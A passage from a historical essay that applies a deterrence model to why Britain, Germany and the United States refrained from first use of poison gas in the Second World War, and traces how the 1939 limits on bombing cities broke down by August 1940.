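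By then Churchill had given a seemingly opposite instruction. On 28 September he ordered a study of retaliation against German civilians on the largest possible scale, and added, "We should never begin, but we must be able to reply." The Air Staff's *Plans for Employment of Gas from the Air in Retaliation* (1940) quotes this order.

He may have meant only that Britain should not be the first to gas cities, and still have thought gas acceptable against German soldiers landing on a British beach. Or he may have changed his mind as the danger receded. Hitler had postponed the invasion eleven days earlier, and although the British government could not be sure of that, the autumn weather was making a landing less likely. The model predicts the second explanation, but the wording of the direction fits the first at least as well.

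In planning against a German invasion, the Air Staff assumed that Britain would use gas only in retaliation. It noted that this had a practical drawback, because crews could load gas bombs immediately but needed about 12 hours to fit the spraying equipment. Dill had wanted to catch the Germans in the confusion of the first landing. If the air force waited for a German gas attack before fitting the equipment, it would probably miss that moment.

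The Air Staff also decided that if Germany gassed British towns as part of an invasion, Britain would use its gas on the landing beaches and on the ports and airfields supporting the invasion, because using limited supplies on German civilians "would not be justified". If Germany gassed British towns without invading, gas bombs would make up about a quarter of the load that British bombers dropped on German cities. Britain therefore planned to spare German cities from gas in the situation where Germany had most to gain by using gas itself. This did not necessarily weaken deterrence, because the plan was secret.

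British intelligence officers thought deterrence mattered. Cavendish-Bentinck, Stephens and colleagues (1940) reported on 17 October that German use of gas would probably depend on whether Germany believed Britain could retaliate more effectively. If the Germans doubted that, they might make gas the main surprise of an invasion.

They would have had some reason for doubt. In January 1941 the service chiefs, Pound, Dill and Portal (1941), reported in *Anti-Gas Defence* that Britain's protection against gas was fairly good but its preparations for retaliation were not. The Chiefs of Staff Committee's *Chemical Warfare* (1941) gave details in February. The navy had no gas shells. The army had filled about 50,000 for its standard field gun but had fuzes for only 23,000, and it had released 20,000 shells to the Middle East. The previous October, the Air Ministry (1940) had expected stocks and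 planned production to keep gas at a quarter of the bomb load indefinitely. By February the stock in hand would have lasted two or three weeks at that rate.

The Germans never landed, so nobody had to choose between Churchill's June minute and his September direction. Britain's restraint in 1940 is therefore almost no evidence of whether a country on the edge of defeat will refrain from using gas. The plans suggest that Britain would have used gas first, since the head of the army and the prime minister were both ready to break a promise that Britain had made only nine months earlier. But ordering preparations is easier than ordering a gas attack, and the staff's objections would have carried much more weight with German bombers based across the Channel.

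### Who wanted gas in Germany

Germany's position in early 1945 was far worse than Britain's in 1940. On 18 March Speer warned Hitler in a memorandum to expect final collapse within four to eight weeks. Speer later read it to the court at Nuremberg, according to the transcript published by Harvard's Nuremberg Trials Project. If we take his estimate to mean that the war was expected to last another one to two months, w was between 0 and 0.5, so with the standard payoffs the threat of retaliation was at best barely enough to deter.

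Most of the evidence about the German advocates of gas also comes from Speer. Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* reproduces his testimony of June 1946, in which he named Goebbels, Ley and Bormann, whom Ambros also later named, and Hermann Fegelein, an SS general in Hitler's circle. Speer said Goebbels and Ley had been discussing tabun and sarin in the autumn of 1944, and that nobody in the military favoured using them. But he knew about these discussions only from the two men's associates, and he admitted he could not tell from his own observation whether they meant to start a gas war.

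Speer also claimed to have stopped the production of nerve agents. In October 1944 he asked Hitler to let the factories close, arguing that air raids had made cyanide and other ingredients scarce. Hitler told him that production had to continue whatever happened. Speer said he cut off the ingredients anyway in November, and that production slowed around the new year and eventually stopped.

In his most dramatic story, he planned to kill Hitler, Goebbels and Bormann by putting poison gas into the ventilation system of Hitler's bunker. In February 1945 he asked the head of his munitions department for one of the new gases, but learned that it would work only if it exploded, which would wreck the thin metal ducts, so he decided to use an older gas. When he inspected the air intake in March, he found that Hitler had just had a four-metre chimney built around it.

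Speer was on trial for his life, partly for using slave labour, and these claims helped his defence. Goebbels and Ley had killed themselves by then, and Bormann was missing, so none of them could contradict him. His statement that the gas factories had worked at full speed until November 1944 is hard to reconcile with SIPRI's figure of 10 to 12 per cent of capacity, even though that figure is an average. Production might have stopped without him, because bombing had damaged the railways and the Red Army was approaching the tabun factory at Dyhernfurth in January 1945.

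Some of Speer's account had outside support. He said that his October letter still existed, and the munitions official gave written testimony about the request for gas. But Speer also said that he had based his argument in the letter on shortages, so it would show that he had tried to reduce production, but not that he did so to prevent a gas war.

### The proposal to renounce the Geneva Convention

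After the Allied bombing of Dresden in February 1945, Goebbels urged Hitler to renounce the 1929 Geneva Convention, which protected prisoners of war. Renouncing it would not have released Germany from the Geneva Protocol on gas. But Speer said that Goebbels wanted Germany to fight without regard for any international agreement, and he suspected Goebbels of using Dresden as an excuse.

German documents confirm that Hitler considered the idea. According to naval minutes of 19 February, quoted in the Nuremberg Trials Project's *Transcript for IMT* (1946), he wanted to answer the bombing of residential districts, show the enemy that Germany would fight by every means, and push the German people to resist to the utmost. The court's judgment on Admiral Dönitz, reproduced by the French history site PHDN, records a further motive given by defence lawyers. They said German soldiers were surrendering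 to the British and Americans in large groups, and Hitler wanted to stop them by depriving them of the treaty's protection.

Dönitz, the head of the navy, advised against renunciation. He thought it better to take any necessary measures "without warning, and at all costs to save face with the outer world". He later said he meant only measures to discipline German troops, but the court did not believe him.

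General Alfred Jodl, the armed forces' chief of operations, also opposed the idea. In a paper he signed on 21 February, he argued that keeping the treaties need not limit Germany at all. If the British sank a German hospital ship, for example, Germany could sink a British one in reprisal and call it a mistake. Hitler dropped the proposal. Jodl later told the court that he had to argue this way because Hitler would have dismissed moral or legal objections and gone ahead.

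The passages the prosecutor read out from these two documents don't mention gas, so they are only indirect evidence about it. They show that in February 1945 Hitler was willing to consider abandoning a major rule of war, and that senior officers could still talk him out of it. They also show that German officers could favour keeping a treaty in public while planning to break it in secret. Secret violations would have been much harder with gas, because a large gas attack is difficult to pass off as an accident.

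### Orders to move the stocks

On 4 February 1945, two weeks before the argument about the Convention, the German high command ordered its forces, according to Legro, to move their gas stocks rather than destroy them, to avoid anything that might give the Allies a pretext for using gas. The transfers had high priority even though, by Speer's estimate, the transport system had only 20 to 50 per cent of its normal capacity.

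The order is better evidence than postwar testimony because the high command issued it during the war and had to give up scarce transport to carry it out. It also suggests that the high command still feared an Allied gas attack three months before Germany surrendered. But Germany could still use an intact stock. In April, after an accident at a depot, the high command recommended halting the transfers and telling the Allies where the gas was. Hitler refused. He may have wanted to keep the option of using the gas, or he may have been unwilling to hand the enemy anything.

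### Why Germany still held back

Fear for German cities could still have influenced anyone who cared about them. If gas attacks on the cities made P equal to −3, the war needed to last only another 1.3 months for retaliation to deter. That was within Speer's mid-March estimate of how much longer the war would last.

The same fear is a poor explanation for Hitler's own restraint in the final weeks. On 19 March he ordered the destruction of Germany's industry, waterworks and food stores. In a letter of 29 March, Speer reminded him that he had said the nation would perish if the war was lost, and that there was no need to preserve even the basis for a primitive existence. Hitler was willing to leave the German people without food or water, so he was unlikely to have held back gas to protect them.

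Germany's loss of air superiority probably mattered more by then, because it limited what gas could achieve and also meant that Allied retaliation would be worse. German bombers had little chance of carrying out a large gas attack, and gas used at the front would often have fallen on German towns. Much of the stock was in storage or being moved. By the time Hitler had no future to protect, he had less to gain from gas than in 1944. He still had something to gain, since German artillery could fire gas shells until the end.

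Officials who hoped to survive the regime had another reason for restraint. The American prosecutor suggested that Speer, like the army, had simply expected Germany to get the worst of a gas war. Speer answered that this was not the only reason. He said the deciding reason, with defeat certain, was that Germany must commit no international crimes that others could hold against its people afterwards.

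Such a person still has a future after the war, even if w is zero. In the model, using gas in the last month gains 2 points, and a 25 per cent chance of losing 8 points to postwar punishment cancels that gain. The Allies had announced in 1943 that they would punish Germans responsible for atrocities, so officials had some reason to weigh that risk.

Fear of a trial would also explain the division that Speer described. Goebbels had tied his life to the regime and killed himself the day after Hitler did, while many generals and civil servants expected to surrender. But Speer had an interest in drawing that division and placing himself on the right side of it. Many German officers had also disliked gas long before defeat was certain, so fear of a trial cannot have been their original reason. And a man who already expected to hang for other crimes had little more to fear from using gas.

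Jodl's paper of February 1945 is better evidence that German leaders were thinking about life after the war, or at least about blame for it. In it he warned against making Germany "stand again as the guilty party before the outside world", as in 1914. Jodl said he chose this argument because Hitler often used it himself, so concern about blame may not have been confined to Hitler's subordinates.

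A leader who wants to use gas needs many people to deliver and fire the shells. Speer said that officials all over Germany quietly helped him obstruct the demolition orders of March 1945, for example by hiding explosives. An order to use gas might have met the same resistance. But disobedience was dangerous. Speer also testified that Hitler had eight officers shot that month for failing to destroy a bridge.

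Legro mentions in a footnote that Frederic Brown, who wrote a history of restraint in chemical warfare, suggested that Hitler might have ordered gas attacks at the end of the war and that his officers did not carry them out. If so, Hitler acted as predicted, but Germany still did not use gas because the men who had to deliver it had futures to protect.

If Hitler never gave the order, Germany is a more serious problem for the prediction. He had thousands of tons of tabun and advisers who reportedly wanted to use it, and he no longer cared what retaliation would do to Germany. Ambros had the impression in May 1943 that Hitler did not want to use gas, and that may still have been true. But Hitler's refusal to stop production in October 1944 makes it hard to believe he had ruled gas out. His restraint still fits the model if he thought gas would gain him nothing by then, but in that case the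 threat of retaliation did not hold him back.

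## Restraint by the side that was winning: Churchill in July 1944 and the American debate over Japan

Churchill in the summer of 1944, and American leaders a year later, considered using gas first. Unlike Hitler in the spring of 1945, they expected to win and had a future to protect, but their enemies were losing the means to hurt them. In Axelrod's model that also undermines deterrence, because the prospect of a long war restrains a country only if the enemy's retaliation would hurt it.

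### Churchill's minute of 6 July 1944

Germany began attacking London with V-1 flying bombs about a week after the Normandy landings. By early July the bombs had killed about 2,700 people and injured 10,000, according to historian Barton Bernstein's American Heritage study of why the Allies did not use gas.

On 6 July Churchill sent General Ismay a long minute, which The Herald prints almost in full. He wanted "a cold-blooded calculation" of how Britain would benefit from using gas, mainly mustard gas. He would use it only if it was a matter of life or death for Britain or would shorten the war by a year. He thought it might be weeks or months before he asked for it, but then he wanted no half measures.

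Churchill believed that Britain could drop twenty tons of gas for every ton the Germans dropped in return, and that German bombers would suffer heavy losses delivering even that. He thought gas could stop work at the flying-bomb launching sites and leave most people in the cities of the Ruhr needing constant medical attention. He considered it less cruel than high explosive, because nearly everyone recovered from it. He dismissed moral objections as fashion, like the length of women's skirts. He argued that in the previous war everybody had used gas and regarded bombing open cities as forbidden, but now everybody bombed cities as a matter of course.

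He also asked why the Germans had not gassed the Normandy beaches, which he called the greatest temptation anyone had ever offered them. He answered that they feared retaliation, and he concluded, "What is to their detriment is to our advantage." That doesn't follow, because an exchange of gas could leave both sides worse off. His premise also counts against his proposal. If only fear of retaliation was stopping Germany from gassing the Allied troops in Normandy, a British first strike would have removed Germany's reason for restraint while those troops were still, as he put it, in danger of being "cooped up in a small area".

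His military chiefs had been far more careful a few weeks earlier. Shortly before the landings, they worried about General Eisenhower's decision to use white phosphorus, which makes smoke and starts fires but also burns people. They thought that using it mainly against troops might break the Geneva Protocol and that Germany might respond with gas. Eisenhower refused to back down, and the dispute reached Churchill on 21 June, after the first assault was over.

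### The planners' reply

On 25 July, after nearly three weeks without an answer, Churchill demanded one within three days. The planners' report listed about 60 German cities with more than 100,000 people. Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, calculated separately that the air force had enough mustard gas to contaminate 900 square miles, more than the combined area of Berlin, Hamburg and four other large cities. Britain had been short of gas in early 1941, but it no longer was.

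The planners nevertheless advised against using gas. It would divert aircraft from bombing German industry and cities, which they considered more effective, and it could hinder the Allied armies' advance. Germany would probably retaliate against England with devastating effect, and might use gas elsewhere in Europe or on Allied prisoners of war. The planners did not believe that starting chemical and biological warfare would have "a decisive effect" on the result or length of the war. The proposal therefore failed Churchill's second test, and with the Allies advancing, it was hard to argue that it met the first.

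Churchill replied on 29 July that he was "not at all convinced by this negative report" but could not "make head against the parsons and the warriors at the same time". He asked the chiefs to keep the matter under review and to raise it again "when things get worse". He had largely postponed the question, but the war went better and he had no occasion to return to it.

In *Churchill and Gas*, Julian Lewis (2013), a member of Parliament who has written a history of British military planning in the 1940s, gives the parsons no credit for the restraint. He points out that the report left out all moral considerations and rejected gas "entirely on military grounds". The Herald, by contrast, writes that the military also feared world condemnation.

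Lewis is right about what the planners wrote, but their report is weak evidence of what they thought. Churchill had told them that considering morality was absurd, and had asked for a study by "sensible people" instead of "psalm-singing uniformed defeatists". An officer who found gas repugnant would have been foolish to say so. He would have looked for military objections, and there were plenty. The report shows that those objections were enough to stop Churchill, but not whether the officers would have looked as hard for objections to a new kind of incendiary.

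The planners were more interested in anthrax, which they called the only Allied biological agent that could probably make a material difference to the war before the end of 1945. But Britain depended on the United States for it and would not have enough until well into that year. Bernstein thinks an ample supply might have tempted Churchill, so at least in this case, Britain may have held back partly because it did not have enough anthrax.

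Neither Churchill nor his planners knew about the German nerve agent tabun, so his ratio of twenty tons to one understated the harm Germany could do in return. The planners had more reason to fear retaliation than they realised.

### Proposals for the Pacific while Germany was still fighting

The American joint army and navy plan of 1938 for war with Japan authorised chemical warfare "from the inception of hostilities", according to Moon, whom Trefz quotes in *Re-examining the History of Chemical Warfare Part IV*. Trefz's explanation is that no enemy could then bomb the United States from across an ocean, so Americans had no retaliation to fear at home. Roosevelt's public promise never to use gas first later ruled out any such plan, and Bernstein believes that it kept some military planners from seriously considering gas.

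Heavy casualties at Tarawa, a small Pacific atoll, revived the idea of using gas against Japan. The United States suffered more than 3,400 casualties in four days while capturing it in November 1943. In mid-December Major General William Porter, head of the Chemical Warfare Service, pleaded with his superiors to start using gas. He argued that it would shorten the war and save American lives, and that American air superiority removed any danger of Japanese reprisals.

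Major General Thomas Handy of the army's Operations Division turned Porter down because using gas in the Pacific would give Germany an excuse to use it against the coming landings in France. Handy did not think any advantage over Japan was worth that risk. German gas therefore gave Japanese soldiers on Pacific islands some protection, even though Germany had not promised to use it in their defense.

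At about the same time, the New York Daily News and the Washington Times-Herald took Porter's side in an editorial headlined "We Should Have Used Gas at Tarawa". Sensitive citizens "shuddered" at it, according to TIME's *Should the U.S. Use Gas?* In the magazine's view, Americans were right to oppose gas but for the wrong reasons, because sensational writing had misled them about what it could do.

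The battle for Iwo Jima in February and March 1945 led General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, to make another proposal for using gas. Marshall later said he had wanted to use it on the next target, Okinawa, before the landing. The gas would have driven the inhabitants into a remote part of the island and kept the Japanese troops in their masks for about a week, leaving them too weak to resist effectively. He blamed the British for stopping him. They feared that Germany, in its last weeks, would respond with gas in Europe.

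Bernstein found no record that Marshall ever discussed the plan with Roosevelt, and he suspects that the British objection was enough to deter Marshall from asking. Fighting on Iwo Jima ended only a week before the landing on Okinawa on 1 April, according to the National WWII Museum, so a proposal prompted by the casualties on Iwo Jima would also have come late in the preparations. Marshall's recollection is better evidence that he liked the idea than that the United States came close to carrying it out.

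### Marshall's case after Germany's surrender

Germany's surrender on 8 May removed the danger that had settled the argument against Porter and, by Marshall's account, ruled out using gas on Okinawa. Support for gas grew quickly among American generals. General Joseph Stilwell recommended it for the invasion of Japan and said the United States was "not bound in any way not to use it". General Douglas MacArthur, the commander in the Pacific, saw no reason not to use "any kind of gas" against Japan immediately.

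Marshall made his own case on 29 May to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, and John McCloy, Stimson's assistant. Japanese soldiers on Okinawa were fighting to the death from caves, and Marshall wanted to use gas against such last pockets of resistance. He said it need not be the newest or most powerful kind, as long as it would "drench them and sicken them" until they could no longer fight. He argued that gas was "no less inhumane than phosphorus and flame throwers", and that the army need not use it on civilians or in densely populated areas.

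Marshall had the Operations Division set out the argument in a paper in early June, and he sent it to the other service chiefs. Bernstein found no reply from Admiral Ernest King, the head of the navy, or from General Henry Arnold, who commanded the air forces. King had already given his opinion that gas was no better than high explosive, "hit for hit and pound for pound". Arnold had earlier rejected a plan to starve Japan by spraying mustard gas on its rice fields, because his staff believed that the same effort would achieve more, and sooner, against other targets.

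Admiral William Leahy, chief of staff to the president, replied on 20 June, reminding Marshall that Roosevelt had categorically ruled out using gas first. Leahy himself objected on principle. In 1944 he had told Roosevelt that gas and germ warfare would "violate every Christian ethic I have ever heard of" and all the known laws of war, and that they amounted to an attack on the enemy's civilians.

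### The gas plan for Kyushu

Marshall had proposed using gas on soldiers in caves, but the Chemical Warfare Service was considering a much larger use of it. American forces were due to land on Kyushu, the southernmost of Japan's main islands, on 1 November 1945 with more than 700,000 troops, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-Gram 057*. The landing was code-named Olympic, and by June the service had completed *A Study of the Possible Use of Toxic Gas in Operation Olympic*. Paul Rogers describes the study in openDemocracy's *By any means necessary*, drawing on work by the military historians Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen.

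| Part of the plan | Opening 15 days | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy bombers against cities, starting 15 days before the landing | More than 56,000 tons | Almost 24,000 tons a month |
| Tactical aircraft against defending troops, starting with the landing | Nearly 9,000 tons | Just under 5,000 tons every 30 days |
| Howitzers and mortars, once ashore | Up to 45 tons a day | Up to 45 tons a day |

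In the opening attacks, American aircraft would thus have dropped more than six times as much gas on cities as on the troops defending Kyushu. The planners chose 50 urban and industrial targets, including 25 cities they considered especially vulnerable. Tokyo was the first target. Japanese cities had narrow streets and few open spaces, and their wooden houses would absorb mustard gas and be very hard to decontaminate. The targets covered 250 square miles of crowded city, and the service estimated that the attacks could well kill five million people and injure another five million.

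That works out at 20,000 deaths per square mile and assumes that half the casualties would die. In the First World War, fewer than 5 per cent of the soldiers exposed to gas died. Japanese civilians had little protection, and the planned mixture included phosgene and hydrogen cyanide, both more lethal than mustard gas, so a higher death rate is plausible. But the estimate came from the part of the army that wanted to use the weapon, and nobody had ever gassed a modern city, so it is weaker evidence of how many people would have died than of what the planners were willing to do.

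The study had grown out of work on retaliation. In April 1944 the service had assessed Tokyo, Nagoya and Osaka for a paper called *Selected Aerial Objectives for Retaliatory Gas Attacks on Japan*. The title Rogers gives for the 1945 study does not mention retaliation. Armies have to prepare for retaliation if they want to deter anyone, but they can use the same target lists and filled bombs to strike first.

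### The arguments against gas

The Operations Division took the threat of Japanese retaliation against allies seriously. Japan had made only about one-eighteenth as much gas as the United States and, without control of the air, could not use it on American troops outside its main islands. It could still gas civilians in China, Manchuria and Korea, but the division expected it to do so "only to a limited extent".

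Japan could clearly gas Chinese people, since it had been doing so for years. It is less clear that the danger of further attacks would have restrained Washington. Roosevelt had promised in 1942 to retaliate for gas attacks on China but had not carried out the threat. American leaders who had not acted to stop existing attacks may not have given up a useful weapon to prevent new ones. The army planners did at least want the allies' consent. They suggested that President Harry Truman, who had succeeded Roosevelt in April, raise the subject with Stalin at the Potsdam Conference in July and afterwards with Chiang Kai-shek, the Chinese leader. They also reported that Britain no longer feared German retaliation, so the objection that Marshall had blamed over Okinawa no longer applied.

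Supply was a more practical problem. The opening air attacks planned for Kyushu add up to about 65,000 tons. That is nearly half the weight of all the chemical agents the United States made during the war, though the figure appears to include the weight of the bombs. Ships would have had to carry the gas across the Pacific while also supplying the largest landing of the war, and starting a gas war took far larger stocks than retaliating. This was a reason to delay using gas rather than give up the idea. The invasion plans did not depend on gas, so the army could have added it later or used it on a smaller scale.

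Gas attacks also depend on the weather. John Pancake, a reader with naval training in chemical warfare, wrote to American Heritage that Bernstein had overlooked the need for clear skies and almost no wind. Bernstein agreed in his reply that these were serious problems, but he thought Marshall and MacArthur had not worried about them, perhaps because they meant to drop the gas from the air well before their troops advanced.

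The argument from reputation was losing force by the summer of 1945. Gallup had asked Americans whether they would approve of using gas on the Japanese if it would shorten the war. According to the National WWII Museum, 75 per cent disapproved in September 1944, 65 per cent in March 1945 and 54 per cent in June. Before the planned invasion, TIME's *Blood Gas Morality* wrongly reported that nobody had asked the public about gas. The Operations Division had seen the polls and proposed "a program of education" to overcome the remaining prejudice against it.

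A 1944 survey of enlisted men in Hawaii does not suggest that soldiers were much keener than civilians to use gas, though they might seem to have had more reason to want it. According to *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo*, 24 per cent favoured starting gas warfare against Japan, and 67 per cent favoured it only in retaliation. Most therefore objected only to using gas first, which was also Roosevelt's public position.

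Truman could have tried to avoid the damage to America's reputation by claiming that Japan had used gas first. The army considered this and warned in a secret report that a "framed incident" would probably not stay hidden for long. Without a pretext, Truman would have had to admit openly that he was breaking Roosevelt's promise.

Law was the weakest restraint, because neither the United States nor Japan had ratified the Geneva Protocol. Stilwell was therefore right about the treaty, but he ignored Roosevelt's public promises.

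Leahy had moral objections, but Marshall apparently did not, at least when the victims were soldiers. Dolan (2013), in *Unthinkable and Tragic*, uses Marshall as an example to argue that a taboo on a weapon can lose its hold on someone when it conflicts with another norm. For Marshall the other norm was presumably his duty to keep his own soldiers alive. The Operations Division conceded that using gas would weaken moral restraints on it, but thought this would make no practical difference, because in any future war an enemy would use chemical and biological weapons on the United States "on the opening day". The war then ending gave little support to that prediction, since Germany had fought for more than five years without using gas on the armies of Britain, the Soviet Union or the United States.

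### Rejected or undecided?

Bernstein concludes that Marshall apparently never took his proposal to Truman. Marshall had an opportunity on 18 June, when McFarland's minutes, in *Memorandum by the Secretary of the Joint Chiefs of Staff*, show that Truman met him, King, Leahy, Stimson and McCloy to discuss the campaign against Japan. In a briefing paper for Potsdam, the Operations Division noted that the Joint Chiefs had informally discussed a change of policy and that any decision to start using gas would have to come from "the highest level". Bernstein found no later important reference to the matter.

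So the American government had neither approved nor rejected the use of gas when Japan surrendered. Roosevelt's policy remained in force because nobody had asked his successor to change it. The decision was also not urgent, because the fighting on Okinawa was over by late June and the United States planned no major new landing until Kyushu, more than four months later.

This makes the case weaker evidence for lasting restraint than it first appears. For about three months after Germany's surrender, the United States faced an enemy that could barely retaliate, and it still did not use gas. But Truman did not have to refuse a general who asked for it during an invasion with heavy casualties. Bernstein thinks Truman might have given in if the war had continued into the winter, because he was less committed to the policy than Roosevelt and casualties were already weakening public opposition.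 But Bernstein also notes that even Marshall called gas useful and never necessary, which is a weak justification for breaking a president's public promise.

### Firebombing and the atomic bomb

It is hard to attribute the American government's restraint over gas to moral concern for civilians when it burned Japan's cities and then dropped atomic bombs on two of them. Marshall said in a 1957 interview (Marshall Foundation, *Marshall Interview Tape14*, 2014) that one night of bombing had killed 100,000 people in Tokyo. The atomic bombs killed at least 110,000 more.

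Fear of retaliation doesn't explain the difference very well either. Japan had no atomic bomb, and it could neither burn American cities nor gas them. It could use more gas in China, but the Operations Division expected little of that.

Military usefulness explains more. The air forces could already destroy cities, and some of their generals thought that bombing them might defeat Japan without an invasion. Marshall said in the interview that the fire raids had not affected Japanese morale as far as the Americans could tell, so it seemed necessary to use the atomic bomb "to shock them into action". He did not expect gas to do that. He wanted gas for killing or disabling troops with fewer losses among his own, and by the summer he was considering atomic bombs for that too. As he remembered it, the rough plan for Kyushu was to give each of the three landing corps up to three atomic bombs to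 use on the defenders and any reinforcements.

Roosevelt had also left Truman different commitments on the two weapons. He had repeatedly condemned gas, but he had started the atomic project in secret and made no public promise about the bomb. Truman could drop an atomic bomb by letting existing plans go ahead, while using gas would have meant reversing a well-known policy. Price and Tannenwald argue more generally in *Norms and Deterrence* that deterrence alone cannot explain the non-use of gas.

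American officials also disagreed about what was wrong with gas and atomic bombs. According to the History News Network's *New Information Spotlights General Dwight D. Eisenhower's Early Misgivings* (2015), Marshall is the only senior American official whose doubts about using atomic bombs on cities were recorded before Hiroshima. He raised them on 29 May, in the same conversation in which he asked for gas. He suggested dropping the first bomb on a purely military target, such as a large naval base, and warning civilians to leave before any attack on a manufacturing area. Two days later, an advisory committee said it preferred as a target a war plant closely surrounded by workers' houses.

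For Marshall, then, the important limit was between soldiers and civilians, and gas could be acceptable if used only against soldiers. That distinction was humane in principle, but the Chemical Warfare Service was already planning to gas 25 cities. A rule against all gas was cruder, and some American soldiers would have died because of it, but violations were much easier to see. It did not protect people in Tokyo or Hiroshima, because it restricted a weapon and not the number of civilians a government could kill. Truman later wrote that the atomic bomb was "far worse than gas or biological warfare" because it murdered civilians wholesale, although his own army had drawn up plans to use gas the same way.

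## How the limits on bombing cities gave way, 1939–1942

Marshall wanted a rule that allowed gas against soldiers but not civilians. Britain and Germany had tried to limit bombing in much the same way in 1939, and within a year each was bombing the other's capital. In *Arms and Influence*, Schelling argued that limits of this kind are fragile because enemies can settle on "no gas" without discussing it, whereas "some gas" leaves open how much, where and against whom. Enemies who cannot negotiate have to guess each other's answers, and if they guess differently at the start, they may lose the chance to keep any limit.

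All the air forces expected to support armies and attack enemy bases, so none would have accepted a ban on all bombing, even though it would have been as simple as the ban on gas. The pledges of September 1939 therefore allowed the bombing of military objectives. When bombs fell on houses, each side had to judge whether the enemy had aimed at them or missed a military objective.

### What counted as a military target

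*The Bombers and the Bombed* (Overy, 2014) describes a British committee that began work in July 1938 on how to "humanise" air warfare. It never found a workable definition of a military objective. The Air Ministry used the meetings to argue that bombing arms factories and their workers was as legitimate as a naval blockade. Since most factories were in towns, this argument alone would have justified attacks on much of urban Germany.

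In August 1939 the Air Ministry concluded that it would be illegal to attack a target that crews could not easily identify because of cloud or darkness. Crews could follow this rule only if their bombers could survive in daylight. In December German fighters inflicted heavy losses on a force of British Wellington bombers over the North Sea. Crews were safer at night, but they couldn't see what they were bombing. *The Road to Total War* (Sallagar, 1969), a study of escalation written for the US Air Force, traces Britain's later policy of bombing whole areas at night partly to daylight losses like these.

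British bombing was inaccurate by day as well as at night. In trials before the war, only about 3 per cent of bombs dropped from high altitude by day were likely to hit the target. The historian Basil Collier, quoted by Sallagar, wrote that crews attacking precise targets in a well-defended city at night had about as much chance of success as "a blind dart player has of throwing a double twenty".

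The word "defended" was also open to interpretation. By long custom, an attacking army could bombard a town held by enemy troops, and Germany classed Warsaw and Rotterdam as such towns. Legro notes that historians still disagree about whether Germany was right to do so.

Britain also had its own conditions, which Germany could not see. In July 1939 the Chiefs of Staff had listed four levels of air attack. The first allowed attacks only on warships at sea, and the second added purely military objectives "in the narrowest sense of the word". The third added targets "as closely related as possible" to military establishments, such as oil plants, whose loss would weaken the enemy's war effort. The fourth allowed Britain to "take the gloves off" and bomb whatever would hurt Germany most, even if many civilians died.

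Britain began the war at the second level. In October 1939 the Cabinet decided it could attack industry in the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, only if Germany killed large numbers of civilians in air attacks on an Allied country or invaded Belgium. Germany could therefore have released Britain from its restraint, in British eyes, by invading Belgium without bombing any Allied town.

### Warsaw and the quiet winter

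Germany tested the limit in the first month of the war. On 25 September 1939 about 400 German aircraft bombed Warsaw, which more than 100,000 Polish soldiers were still defending, and the city surrendered within three days. Estimates of civilian deaths run to about 25,000, but they cover the whole siege and include people killed by artillery. Germany bombed the city to force a surrender, not in reprisal for any Polish attack on German cities, and the garrison gave it a legal argument for the bombing.

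Britain believed that the German air force had broken its promise in Poland, but it did not respond by bombing Germany. According to the Cabinet minutes of October, the main reason was that Britain did not want to start while its air strength "remained inferior to Germany's". The French were even more cautious, and their generals would not approve any British raid that might lead Germany to bomb French cities. Both governments discussed the danger at the time and changed their plans because of it, which is good evidence that fear of retaliation restrained the Allies during the first winter.

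There is much less evidence that the same fear restrained Germany. Its bombers could not mount a sustained attack on Britain until they had bases in the Low Countries and France, and Sallagar thinks Hitler was also saving attacks on cities for an enemy already close to defeat. In the model of repeated choices, the gain from striking first (T) was low for Germany that winter, so Germany did not need the threat of reprisal to hold back.

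### The Ruhr and Rotterdam, May 1940

Germany invaded the Netherlands, Belgium and France on 10 May 1940. The next night 37 British bombers attacked industrial and transport targets in Mönchengladbach, a town in the Rhineland, and killed four people. In Overy's view, Britain ended the mutual restraint of September 1939 with this raid. Legro is less sure that the government intended the raid. The Cabinet was still debating from day to day whether to allow such attacks, and one historian has speculated that Bomber Command acted on its own authority.

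On 14 May German bombers attacked Rotterdam while its commander was negotiating a surrender. The German ground commander, General Schmidt, had asked for dive-bombers to hit Dutch positions, but Göring and his subordinate Kesselring sent larger aircraft with heavier loads. Schmidt tried to call off the attack by firing red flares, but at least half the crews missed or ignored them. First reports gave 30,000 civilian casualties; a postwar investigation found that 980 people had died. Sallagar thinks Göring and Kesselring were probably lying when they denied knowing about the negotiations. Even so, the attack began as support for troops besieging a city, though Britain understood it as the start of unlimited air war.

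On 15 May the Cabinet approved attacks on industry in the Ruhr, and almost 100 bombers set off that night. They achieved very little, but Britain had moved from the second level of the Chiefs of Staff's list to the third.

In deciding to bomb the Ruhr, ministers seem mostly to have been carrying out an existing plan that they had hesitated over until Rotterdam. The British official histories agree that Rotterdam prompted the decision, and the inflated death toll must have made it easier. But the Cabinet had been under pressure to bomb the Ruhr for four days, the French front was collapsing, and Germany's invasion of Belgium had already met one of the conditions set in October. The Mönchengladbach raid also came three days before Rotterdam. Sallagar believes that Britain would have begun bombing German industry sooner or later even without Rotterdam.

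### Germany does not answer

Under permanent retaliation, or even Tit for Tat, Germany should have hit back at once. It didn't. Legro reports that German bombers made no comparable attacks during the whole western campaign, except for four days in June when they bombed aircraft factories in Paris and fuel stores in Marseilles. Göring wanted revenge on Britain, but Hitler brushed the idea aside. He supposed that somebody in London had lost his head over the disaster in France, or that the air force had acted without permission. (This comes from one of his staff officers, General Warlimont, speaking after the war.)

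For more than three months, British aircraft bombed targets in German towns while Hitler kept his air force from attacking London, which shows that a violation did not automatically start a chain of reprisals. He had reasons to hold back, since his bombers were busy helping the army, the British raids did little damage, and he expected Britain to make peace once France had fallen.

Britain had meanwhile begun to value its raids' effect on civilians, before any German bomb had fallen on central London. On 8 July Churchill wrote that the only thing that could bring Hitler down was "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack by very heavy bombers". That month Sir Charles Portal, then head of Bomber Command, asked for a longer and more scattered list of targets, partly to spread alarm. The Air Ministry still told him that night bombing must never become indiscriminate.

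### London and Berlin, August 1940

By August the German air force was trying to destroy Britain's fighter defences before a possible invasion. On the night of the 24th about a dozen of its bombers bombed London. Their targets that night included oil tanks at Thameshaven, some twenty miles east of the city, and aircraft factories at Rochester and Kingston. The bombs started fires in the City, London's financial district, and wrecked homes in Bethnal Green and elsewhere. Four people died, according to Legro. Hitler had expressly forbidden attacks on London, and historians generally accept that the crews had lost their way or misjudged their aim.

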